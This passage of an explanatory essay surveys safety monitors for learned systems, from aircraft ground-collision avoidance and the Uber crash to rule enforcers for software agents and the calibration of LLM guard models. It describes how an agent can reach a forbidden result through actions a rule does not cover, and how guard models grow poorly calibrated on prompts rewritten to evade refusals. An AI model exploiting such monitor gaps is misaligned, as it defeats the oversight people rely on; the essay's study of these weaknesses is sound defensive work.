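An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the monitor prevents 90% of crashes into stationary obstacles and 40% of crashes with vehicles that cross the car's path. If 70% of the network's crashes are into stationary obstacles, coverage is 75%. Suppose further training then reduces that share to 35%. Coverage drops to 57.5%, although the monitor still prevents the same percentage of each kind of crash. If the network's total crash rate also falls from 0.60 to 0.42 per kilometre, as it did in the experiment, its rate of crashes with crossing vehicles rises from 0.18 to 0.27 per kilometre.

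Training could make some kinds of crash more common. Bloomfield and colleagues observed something similar in a network that classifies computer traffic as harmless or an attack. Retraining on more data raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network got 784 of the 170,603 test items wrong that it had previously got right. These new errors made up nearly half of all its remaining errors. They warn that if a network has been compensating for a weakness in a LiDAR channel, retraining could remove that protection, though they had not studied whether this happens in practice.

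Terrosi and colleagues say their result proves that the effect exists but doesn't show how common it is. Even at its best, their car crashed every few kilometres. They trained only one network, so another training run might have shown a different pattern. They also designed the experiment so that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one. The monitor raised false alarms at 0.4% to 1% of the moments when no alarm was needed. At ten simulation steps a second, a rate of 0.5% means one false alarm every 20 seconds on average, so a real car with this monitor would keep braking needlessly.

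For future work, they proposed more thorough training, repeated training runs and a simulation in which false alarms can cause accidents. They also asked whether using the monitor's alarms to train the network would reduce coverage further, since the network would learn to avoid the situations the monitor detects. No published follow-up appears to have tested any of this.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the network and the monitor together every time the network changes, which takes far more work than testing each one separately. Measuring coverage for each kind of hazard could reduce the work. If coverage within each kind stayed the same after retraining, developers would need only the new mix of failures to recalculate total coverage. They would still have to check that it had stayed the same, because the remaining failures of each kind may be harder for the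 monitor to detect.

If a monitor never misses a hazard, retraining can't shift failures to cases it misses. But building a monitor without machine learning doesn't guarantee that it will catch every hazard. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor was a simple LiDAR check with its own sensor, and even at its best it missed a quarter of the crashes.

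## Can the danger be written down as a rule?

A rule catches only the dangers that engineers can express in quantities the monitor measures. Ferreira and colleagues write that a hazard analysis usually produces an objective in ordinary language, such as "the robot must not collide with a human", which engineers then translate into a condition on sensor readings. For a mobile robot in a factory, this is easy because the monitor can compare the braking distance with the distance to anything the laser detects. It is much harder for a car, which should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, because distances alone don't distinguish the two.

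### Flying into the ground

Flying into the ground is close to an ideal danger for a written rule, because the ground doesn't move and is already mapped. Such crashes are also common. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics in which they account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The aircraft is usually undamaged before the crash. The pilot has passed out in a tight turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target.

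The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has flown on F-16s since late 2014. It monitors a human pilot, but its rule would be the same if an AI were flying. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, it uses GPS and a digital terrain map to scan the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected position. It calculates whether a recovery started now would clear the ground. At the last moment when a recovery would work, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5g.

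The central quantity is the height the aircraft will lose before it stops descending. A US patent, *Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device*, describes a system that calculates this height from the aircraft's current state and uses it to set the altitude for the pull-up. The F-16's own program is more complex, but a simplified version of the calculation is

*h* = *Vt* sin γ + *V*²(1 − cos γ) / ((*n* − 1)*g*)

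where *V* is the speed, γ the angle of the dive, *t* the time needed to roll level, *n* the strength of the pull in multiples of *g*, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the height lost during the roll. The second treats the pull-up as part of a circle flown at constant speed. In a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s, with one second to roll and a 5g pull, the aircraft loses 100 metres in the roll and 137 in the pull-up, or 237 in all. In a 60-degree dive it loses 683.

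This is the braking rule again, with height in place of distance.

The designers' harder problem was false alarms. According to the patent, crews often disable a system that gives many nuisance alarms. An evaluation for light aircraft sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, counts both inappropriate interventions and inappropriate failures to intervene as nuisances. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) adds a "do no harm" principle. The recovery must not injure the pilot, overstress the aircraft or send it out of control, and the pilot must be able to intervene.

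Auto GCAS avoids most nuisance alarms by waiting. It takes over only after the point at which a pilot could have reacted, and then hands control back (Aviation Today, 2018). A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground will normally have pulled up already, so the system rarely has to infer the pilot's intentions. Waiting requires precise timing, because an error of half a second in the 30-degree dive would lose the aircraft 50 metres of height.

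Waiting also requires a fallback maneuver as strong as a fighter jet's. If an aircraft could pull only 2g, the second term would be four times as large and the recovery would have to start about four seconds earlier. At that point, an attentive pilot might still be about to pull up, and the system would interrupt. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today in 2018 that they had no plans for such a system in the near future.

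The system has a good record. By the autumn of 2010, developers had flown 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. By the rule of thumb for failure-free tests, this supports a failure rate below about 0.2%, provided that the tests resembled real emergencies. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, figures that the head of its Israeli branch gave as a minimum in December 2026, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who was unconscious and less than four seconds from impact when the jet rolled upright and climbed. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy now plans to install the system on two of its own jet types.

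Saves are hard to count because the pilot might have recovered anyway. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a disagreement over the F-22, which flies a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one of them. A list of saves also leaves out needless pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't confirm the estimate in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

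Even here, the rule can fail if its inputs are wrong or missing. The calculation can't account for a new mast that isn't on the terrain map. After an F-16 crashed off Taiwan in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor cautioned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. He said the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and can't act if that computer has failed.

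### A pedestrian crossing the road

Obstacles on a road are harder to write rules for than terrain because they move and no map shows them. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in a 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

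Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to settle on what she was. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted an imminent collision. It then waited one second because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms from causing hard braking. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

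A rule based on distance would not have needed those classifications. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h (19.4 m/s) and needed about 25 metres to stop at the braking rate used in Bansal and colleagues' simulations (7.5 m/s²). The software placed her partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 29 metres away. A check that braked at once for anything in the car's path would have stopped it just in time if the brakes responded within about a fifth of a second. Full braking starting 1.2 seconds before impact would still have cut the impact speed to about 5 m/s.

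The margin is thin because the pedestrian was walking across the road. A rule that triggers braking only once a pedestrian enters the lane acts late, and one that triggers it for everybody near the kerb would make the car unusable in a city. To act earlier without stopping constantly, the monitor has to predict where the person will go, and Uber's software got that prediction wrong.

The car, a Volvo, already had a second system that might have helped, its factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their own software was driving. According to the NTSB report, they did this because Volvo's and Uber's radars could have interfered with each other and because the car's brake unit had no way to choose between commands from two systems.

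Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and 20 variations of one crash are weak evidence about other roads. But the results do suggest that an independently built system would probably have saved her life. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

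The case only partly supports simple monitors, though it is often told as an argument for them. Volvo's system used a camera and radar to recognise pedestrians and cyclists, so it was not a pure distance rule. It was distinct from Uber's system because it came from another company, had its own sensors and did one narrow job. The case is better evidence for separating the monitor from the system it watches than for keeping machine learning out of the monitor. It also shows how fear of false alarms can keep a braking system from working, since Uber responded to that fear by disabling one system and delaying the other. The engineers of Auto GCAS instead calculated how long their system could safely wait.

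### A real roll that looked like bad data

American Airlines Flight 903 had a monitoring rule that was easy to compute, but it used a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a proxy for faulty data, which nobody can measure directly. The rule ran on the Airbus A300's symbol generators, the computers that draw the cockpit displays, and was meant to keep false readings from the pilots. The symbol generators had similar limits for pitch angle and airspeed, and a breach of any limit made the computer restart and test itself for several seconds.

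On 12 May 1997, the aircraft stalled at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida, rolled steeply left and right, and fell more than 3,000 feet. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) reports that the flight recorder confirmed the roll was real. The computers restarted, and for two to three seconds, by the captain's estimate, the screens showed a white diagonal line instead of the instruments, leaving the pilots with only the standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest."

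The crew recovered from the stall, though one passenger was seriously hurt. In its record of the 1997 accident, the NTSB blames the crew for letting the airspeed fall and for poor recovery technique. The monitor didn't cause the stall, but it made the recovery harder by removing correct information when the pilots most needed it.

Testing in ordinary flight would not have revealed the problem, because a passenger aircraft almost never rolls that fast. Airbus told the NTSB that it knew of no earlier report of such a reset during an upset (a serious loss of normal flight attitude).

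The NTSB recommended changing the software so that the reset would not occur during an upset. This is difficult because the computer would have to detect the upset from the same readings it has flagged as possibly false, so it needs further evidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest combining the available sensor data in a more sophisticated way. For example, if the roll rate, bank angle and airspeed all change as they would in a real stall, a data fault is much less likely. Such a check would involve more than comparing one reading with one number, but it could still consist of physics and written rules.

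A milder response would also have helped. If the computer had left the readings on the screen and marked them as doubtful, the false alarm would have distracted the pilots only briefly.

### Finding a runway

For some aircraft tasks, no simple measurement can stand in for the error a monitor has to catch. For example, an aircraft could work out its position during landing from a camera image, but a neural network would first have to find the runway in that image. In April 2026, in a rare side-by-side comparison on one task, Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on such a network: a fixed rule, a statistical check on the image, and a check on the network's internal activity.

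The first monitor enforces the conditions the designers set for using the network: the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, no more than 4 degrees to either side, and within limits on roll, pitch and yaw. GPS and motion sensors can supply all of these values, so the monitor needs only a handful of comparisons. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify monitors of this kind.

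The second, an out-of-distribution monitor, measures an image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training set. The third monitor checks the values in the network's last layer before the output. Like the monitors of Wu and colleagues, it uses boxes, here drawn only around values from correct detections.

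The network trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one was at least 70% of their combined area. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20% of the test images. The table restates the results as shares of the network's wrong and correct outputs.

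| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Rejected images on which the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal activity | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Conditions + statistics | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| Conditions + activity | 37% | 25% | 27% |
| Statistics + activity | 35% | 25% | 26% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

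Picking images at random would give 20% in the last column, so the first two monitors are hardly better than chance at finding the network's errors. Only the monitor that reads internal activity clearly beats chance, and it still misses four errors in five.

Dario and colleagues rightly stress that the monitors complement each other, because the gains nearly add up when they are combined, but most of the apparent benefit of combining them comes from rejecting more images. The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, while three that rejected images at random, at the same rates, would catch about 43%.

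This is a harsh test of the first monitor, which is meant to detect when the aircraft is outside the permitted approach, not to find the network's errors. Outside that approach, the aircraft shouldn't rely on the network even when it is right. The rule does this job well. But when the aircraft is two miles out on a normal descent, the rule can only confirm that position and can't detect that the network has drawn its box around a taxiway.

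The operating conditions also required clear daylight and no fog, but the monitor couldn't check this because the data supplied with the images didn't include the weather. Dario and colleagues therefore damaged the test images in five ways, at three strengths each, and tested the other two monitors on them. These are four of the 15 results.

| Damage to the image | Network wrong | Image statistics: wrong / correct outputs rejected | Internal activity: wrong / correct outputs rejected |
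|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The image check rejected every image with heavy noise, which is sensible because the network was nearly always wrong on them. It also rejected almost every image with heavy fog, although the network was still right on 71% of those. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images are rare. The frosted-glass blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the network's error rate but hardly changed the four statistics, and the image check rejected a larger share of the correct outputs than of the wrong ones.

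The monitor of internal activity did worst where the network did. In heavy noise, it caught 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the few correct outputs, because it relied on evidence from the network it was watching, which the noise had corrupted. Dario and colleagues conclude that engineers should filter out damaged images first and use this monitor only on the rest.

They illustrated the categories with simple versions of each monitor, so better ones may exist. Still, they conclude that the monitors leave the system unavailable too much of the time for safety-critical use. On this task, the written rule was certifiable but couldn't detect the error, and the learned monitors were neither certifiable nor accurate enough.

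### A closed road with nothing in the way

In the landing study, engineers could define the error once they knew where the runway was, but some road hazards depend on what a scene means, and the scene can look physically safe. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). One car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

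An obstacle-distance rule might not flag any of this. A newly closed lane may be empty. Patrol cars that block the traffic are obstacles, but if there is room beside them, a path around them can pass every distance check. Bansal and colleagues' proof of which obstacles a LiDAR check must detect would still hold, but it would not address the danger, which comes from what the cones and patrol cars mean and from workers who may be standing further on.

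Engineers can write part of the danger down as a rule. "Do not enter a closed lane" is clear, and a car could apply it if the road authority supplied an up-to-date list of closures. The rule fails when the list misses a change, such as a crew moving its cones an hour early or the police stopping traffic after a crash. Recognising the closure from how it looks then requires the learned perception that the rule was meant to check. A written rule can still limit the harm when that perception is in doubt, for example by capping the speed near anything that resembles a cone.

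Waymo has not published what its validation layer did in these incidents, so the incidents are evidence about the kind of hazard but not about whether that layer failed.

### Commands a rule can check

Software agents look like a better case for written rules, because their actions are already text in a formal language. A monitor doesn't need a camera to establish that an agent is about to run a command that deletes a folder. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) built a rule language on this basis, *AgentSpec*. Each rule has three parts:

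- a trigger, such as the agent being about to run a shell command
- one or more conditions, such as the command deleting files outside the project folder
- a response, such as stopping the agent, asking the user or substituting a safer action.

The enforcer checks the rules before an action takes effect, which adds only milliseconds. Wang and colleagues tested it on agents that write and run code, simulated household robots and simulated self-driving cars. In these tests, it prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous robot actions and all traffic violations.

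These rates are far higher than those of the landing monitors, but they come from an easier test, because they measure how well rules work against hazards that somebody had thought of. A second experiment gives some idea of how much the results depend on who writes the rules. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them instead, the rules flagged 87% of the risky code and 71% of the hazardous robot actions, and they prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. The enforcement program was equally reliable both times, so wrong or missing rules account for the difference.

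A condition in such a rule has to be something a program can compute from the action and the current state. A program can check whether a path lies outside the project folder, but it can't check whether a file is the only copy of the customer's records unless it can also search every backup. An agent may also get the same result through an action the rule doesn't cover. For example, a rule against the delete command doesn't stop a script that overwrites each file with nothing. A rule against such scripts would require predicting what a piece of code will do, which no program can do in every case. Allowing only listed actions, instead of forbidding listed ones, would block these workarounds, but it would also take away much of the freedom that makes an agent useful.

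*AgentSpec* allows for judgement in its responses, since a rule can refer a doubtful action to the user or have the language model re-examine its own plan. In the second case, the rule triggers the check, but the model has to identify what is wrong. This offers little independence because the model being monitored is checking itself.

Rules can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Reading a customer file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak the data. A rule can forbid that pair if someone foresees it, but there are too many longer sequences to list. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Pro2Guard* (2025) that rule systems such as *AgentSpec* lack foresight and typically respond only when unsafe behaviour is imminent or has already happened. Their system uses records of past agent behaviour to learn how often each state leads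 to another, and it intervenes when the estimated probability of reaching an unsafe state passes a threshold. People still have to define "unsafe" by hand.

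## Is reported confidence accurate, and does it improve decisions?

*Pro2Guard* acts on an estimated probability, so a wrong estimate can lead to a wrong intervention. The same is true of any system that acts on a monitor's reported confidence. Researchers have compared reported confidence with actual results for language-model guards, small cars and robot arms, and psychologists have tested how people respond to graded warnings.

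### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort a monitor's verdicts into bands by reported confidence. In each band, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were correct. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts:

ECE = sum over all bands of (*n* / *N*) × |share correct − average confidence|

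where *n* is the number of verdicts in the band and *N* is the total. Here is an invented example with 1,000 verdicts.

| Confidence band | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 88% | 9 | 6.3 |

The ECE is 8.8 percentage points. This monitor is overconfident in every band, but ECE measures only the size of each gap, so an equally underconfident monitor would have the same score.

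### Nine guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. Guard models are classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. Most answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", so the researchers converted the raw scores for the two words into probabilities.

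None of the nine guards was well calibrated. Researchers typically regard an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% as poor. On users' prompts, which six of the guards can check, average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On models' answers, which all nine can check, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%.

Six of the nine models tended to be overconfident. On one set of 1,725 prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.4% of the harmless prompts in that set and missed 34.9% of the harmful ones, so most of its errors were harmful prompts it missed.

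Liu and colleagues found that the guards were much worse calibrated on prompts that attackers had rewritten to get past a model's refusals. Averaged over the six guards, ECE rose from 21% on ordinary prompts to 51% on the rewritten ones. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the rise, because the three guards tested for it had lower ECE on the longest prompts than on the shortest. On answers, ECE was 21% without attacks and 20% with them. The researchers suggest that an attack changes the prompt more than the answer.

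Under attack, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% but an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are right, and a score that high means at most about 13% of WildGuard's verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, so if both figures are right, most of WildGuard's ECE must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. Underconfidence alone can't explain Llama Guard's ECE of 69%, because a guard that chooses between two verdicts always has at least 50% confidence in its choice.

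A guard's calibration also depends on the model it watches. Llama Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. These figures are rough because they come from only 69 and 45 answers, but they suggest developers should recheck a guard's calibration whenever they replace the model it watches.

Two small tests help explain these errors. In the first, Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard two prompts that asked for nothing. It put the probability of "safe" at 75.5% when the prompt was a single space and at 18.2% when it was just the word "unsafe". In the second, the guards judged a blank answer. Llama Guard 3 gave it a 63% chance of being safe after a harmless prompt and 16% after a harmful one, so it was partly judging the prompt.

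### What recalibration repaired

Developers can correct a guard's confidence without retraining the guard. One method, temperature scaling, divides the guard's raw outputs by a number *T*, which developers choose using labelled examples. If the raw outputs for "unsafe" and "safe" differ by 4, the guard's confidence is 98%. With *T* = 2, it drops to 88%. The verdict stays the same because dividing both outputs by *T* doesn't change which one is larger.

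Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. Developers give the guard a blank input, record the probability it assigns to each verdict, and divide its probabilities for real inputs by those values. Llama Guard gives a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe. If it gives a real prompt 80%, the corrected values are 0.80/0.755 for "safe" and 0.20/0.245 for "unsafe", which become a 56% chance of "safe" when rescaled to add up to one. A prompt that started at 70% would end at 43%, so this method can change the verdict.

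The table averages the ECE that Liu and colleagues report over the six guards that check prompts and the nine that check answers.

| What the guards checked | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 21.1% | 20.5% | 21.5% |
| Prompts rewritten by attackers | 50.8% | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Answers, ordinary benchmarks | 21.3% | 19.8% | 26.4% |
| Answers, attack benchmark | 20.3% | 18.1% | 24.6% |

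Neither method came close to solving the problem. Contextual calibration improved five of the six guards on ordinary prompts, but it made WildGuard so much worse that the average error rose slightly. The average error also rose when the guards judged answers.

Temperature scaling worked better when the researchers set *T* using examples of the same kind as the test prompts. Using a single set of 450 prompts for every benchmark reduced Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while using 100 matching examples reduced it to 19.9%. But developers can't collect examples of attacks that haven't been invented yet.

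### Newer guards

Later work has tried to improve calibration during training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to be less sensitive to wording. This cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on one benchmark, but the error remained above 20%. *UniGuard* (2026) trains on the same case in several formats. If a guard is 98% confident in one format but gives the correct verdict an average probability of 70% in the others, training pushes the 98% towards 70%. The method penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a person can review a doubtful case.

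Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, changed how the guard reaches its verdict. Their LLaDA-Guard hides some words of the text and estimates how likely those words are if the text is unsafe, and how likely they are if it is safe. Its score is

*s* = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

and the probability that the text is unsafe is 1 / (1 + *e*^−*s*), if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A score of 2 gives 88%. The idea is that the guard has to account for the whole text and can't rely on a single alarming word. By default it repeats the estimate with three random choices of hidden words for each of the two labels, so it takes more computing than a guard that makes one prediction.

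Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on seven benchmarks. The table shows six of the guards. The ranking score measures how well a guard places harmful texts above harmless ones. The last column is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the guard gave to the right verdict, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

| Guard | F1 | Ranking score | ECE | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
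| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9 | 92.7 | 8.75% | 0.33 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 92.7 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard | 83.2 | 90.6 | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 82.8 | 94.1 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.1 | 87.3 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8 | 84.1 | 12.7% | 1.69 |

Strong classifiers were not always well calibrated. Qwen3Guard ranked texts best but had the highest ECE of these six, while Llama Guard 3 was a much weaker classifier with the second-lowest ECE. LLaDA-Guard did well on both classification and calibration. Wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence made up a low share of all LLaDA-Guard's verdicts and a substantially higher share of Qwen3Guard's.

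LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%, but it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks, and its results ranged from 1.9% to 16%. The average isn't directly comparable with the 2024 results. WildGuard's ECE was 14.4% on prompts and 18.8% on answers in the earlier study but 10.9% in this one, so some of the apparent progress comes from the choice of benchmarks. Lek and colleagues warn that their results don't guarantee robustness to attackers who adapt.

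### Cars and robots in changed conditions

Recalibration works for vehicles too when conditions stay the same. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) trained networks to predict from camera images whether a system would still be safe some steps later. The systems, all simulated or small-scale, were a racing car, a DonkeyCar (a small self-driving car) and a cart balancing a pole. The raw predictions were typically overconfident, and recalibration consistently reduced ECE, even for predictions far ahead.

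Changed conditions are harder to correct for. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a physical DonkeyCar under four kinds of real-world change. Ordinary temperature scaling uses one fixed *T*, so a value that suits normal conditions may leave the predictor overconfident in others. The paper's method raises *T*, which lowers confidence, when a second model classifies the scene as anomalous. This can help only if the second model detects the change. In the runway tests, the image statistics failed to detect frosted-glass blur.

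*VLAConf* (2026) estimates the chance that a robot will complete its task. When objects, layout, camera or lighting changed, its estimates remained useful only after developers recalibrated it for the new conditions. With one robot model, changes in lighting or in the meaning of the task still produced a high log penalty, even though the robot usually succeeded. The paper suggests that the cause was a few failures for which the estimated chance of success had been too high.

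*SAFECAST* (2026) adds runs under altered conditions to the data it uses to train a failure detector and set its threshold. This improved detection in simulation and on a real robot arm. According to the paper, performance may still drop under changes the added runs didn't cover, and the method doesn't restore the formal guarantee of conformal prediction when conditions change arbitrarily.

### A low average can hide a dangerous error

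Under the cost-based rule, a car may have to intervene when the chance of danger exceeds 0.1%. Suppose a monitor reports a 0.05% chance of danger in each of 100,000 situations, and 500 are dangerous instead of the expected 50. The car carries on every time, although the true risk is 0.5%, five times the threshold. Yet the ECE for these estimates is only 0.45 percentage points, about a twentieth of LLaDA-Guard's.

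The bands used to calculate ECE can hide the problem completely. Liu and colleagues used 15 equal bands, so the top band covers all confidence above 93.3%. A "safe" verdict with a reported 6% chance of danger falls in the same band as one with a reported 0.01% chance. If the first overstates the danger and the second understates it, the errors can cancel out within that band.

Llama Guard 4's ECE was almost the same as NemoGuard's, but its log penalty was more than three times as large. Its penalty of 1.69 was also well above the 0.69 that a guard would get by always answering "50%". The likely cause is a number of mistakes made with near-certainty, which ECE can conceal because it is an average. The log penalty for a wrong verdict is 0.9 at 60% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%.

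Some guards don't produce useful scores between zero and one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that writes out its reasoning with one that gives only a label. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs, it caught only about a tenth as many harmful inputs as before. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

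To check a reported risk of "below 0.1%", developers need many cases in which the monitor reported that figure. If about 3,000 independent cases include no dangerous ones, they support the figure with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true risk were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no dangerous cases in 3,000 would be 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. If one case turns out to be dangerous, developers need about 4,700 in total for the same confidence.

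A good monitor may fail this test. If the true risk is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 cases is only 22%. The cases also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 3,000 in five minutes, but images from five minutes of driving on one empty road are closer to a single case.

The number of test cases needed also depends on the statistical method. Bensalem and colleagues write such guarantees as P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, so this claim has ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. Supporting it with Hoeffding's inequality, which they suggest for their boxes, would take about 1.5 million failure-free cases, because the inequality's bound does not tighten when failures are rare.

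Recorded failures are scarce for monitors of software agents, as they are for robot failure detectors. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a monitor whose threshold is set from *n* labelled violations can't certify a miss rate below about 1/(*n* + 1) unless it blocks every action.

Less demanding thresholds are much easier to check. In the earlier example of a car with a lorry close behind, the threshold for an emergency stop was 10%, and 29 failure-free cases are enough to support a claim of "below 10%" with 95% confidence. Developers can therefore properly test reported confidence at moderate thresholds long before they can test it at 0.1%.

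### When hazards are rare

Even a very accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is hazardous, and a monitor detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe situations. In a million situations, there are 100 hazards and 999,900 safe situations. The monitor raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is real is

99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

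or about one in 100. Detecting every hazard would barely change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

Someone who reviews an agent's commands and receives 20 alarms a day from such a monitor will see a real one about every five days, after roughly 100 false ones.

The monitor could help by separating strong alarms from weak ones. Suppose that with a stricter threshold it still catches 70 of the 100 hazards and raises a false alarm in only 0.01% of safe situations.

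| Signal | Real | False | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alarm | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Weak warning | 29 | 9,899 | 0.3% |

The reviewer can now focus on 170 alarms instead of 10,098. But 29 of the hazards are among the nearly 10,000 weak warnings, and they are easy to miss if people start to ignore those warnings.

### Experiments with likelihood alarms

Psychologists call an alarm that reports several levels of probability a likelihood alarm. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for a signal, and an automated monitor told them how likely a signal was. The likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks, and didn't necessarily add to their load. But only four people took part, and the likelihood alarms worked better than plain ones only when the workload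 was high.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested 60 people in the same simulated chemical plant that Wiczorek and colleagues used for their study of 44 students. Participants again solved subtraction problems and chose which containers to repair. Half had the plain alarm and half had the three-stage version, whose strong alarms and warnings were right as often as in the other study. Before deciding, half of each group could also look at a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty.

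| Could they check? | Signal | Repaired at once | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Plain alarm | about 70% | – |
| No | Strong alarm | 99% | – |
| No | Warning | 31% | – |
| Yes | Plain alarm | 1% | 92% |
| Yes | Strong alarm | 63% | 37% |
| Yes | Warning | 1% | 92% |

People trusted the graded system more, whether or not they could check its signals. They also solved more subtraction problems with it, which Wiczorek and Manzey attribute to the time saved by responding to or checking fewer signals.

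The graded system reduced wrong decisions only when people couldn't check for themselves; when they could, both groups made equally few. People who approve an agent's commands can often check, because they can read each command before deciding. For them, grading may save time without making decisions more accurate. But real checks are slower and less conclusive than looking at the picture in the experiment, so reviewers may skip more of them.

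Two later experiments did not reproduce the gain in attention. In the study of 44 students, Wiczorek and colleagues found that graded alarms brought no benefit for the subtraction task. They suggest this was because people with the plain alarm responded to fewer alarms than before, 55% instead of 70%, which left less time for graded alarms to save. The 2019 follow-up by Zirk and colleagues, *Do we really need more stages?*, also found no difference in the subtraction task.

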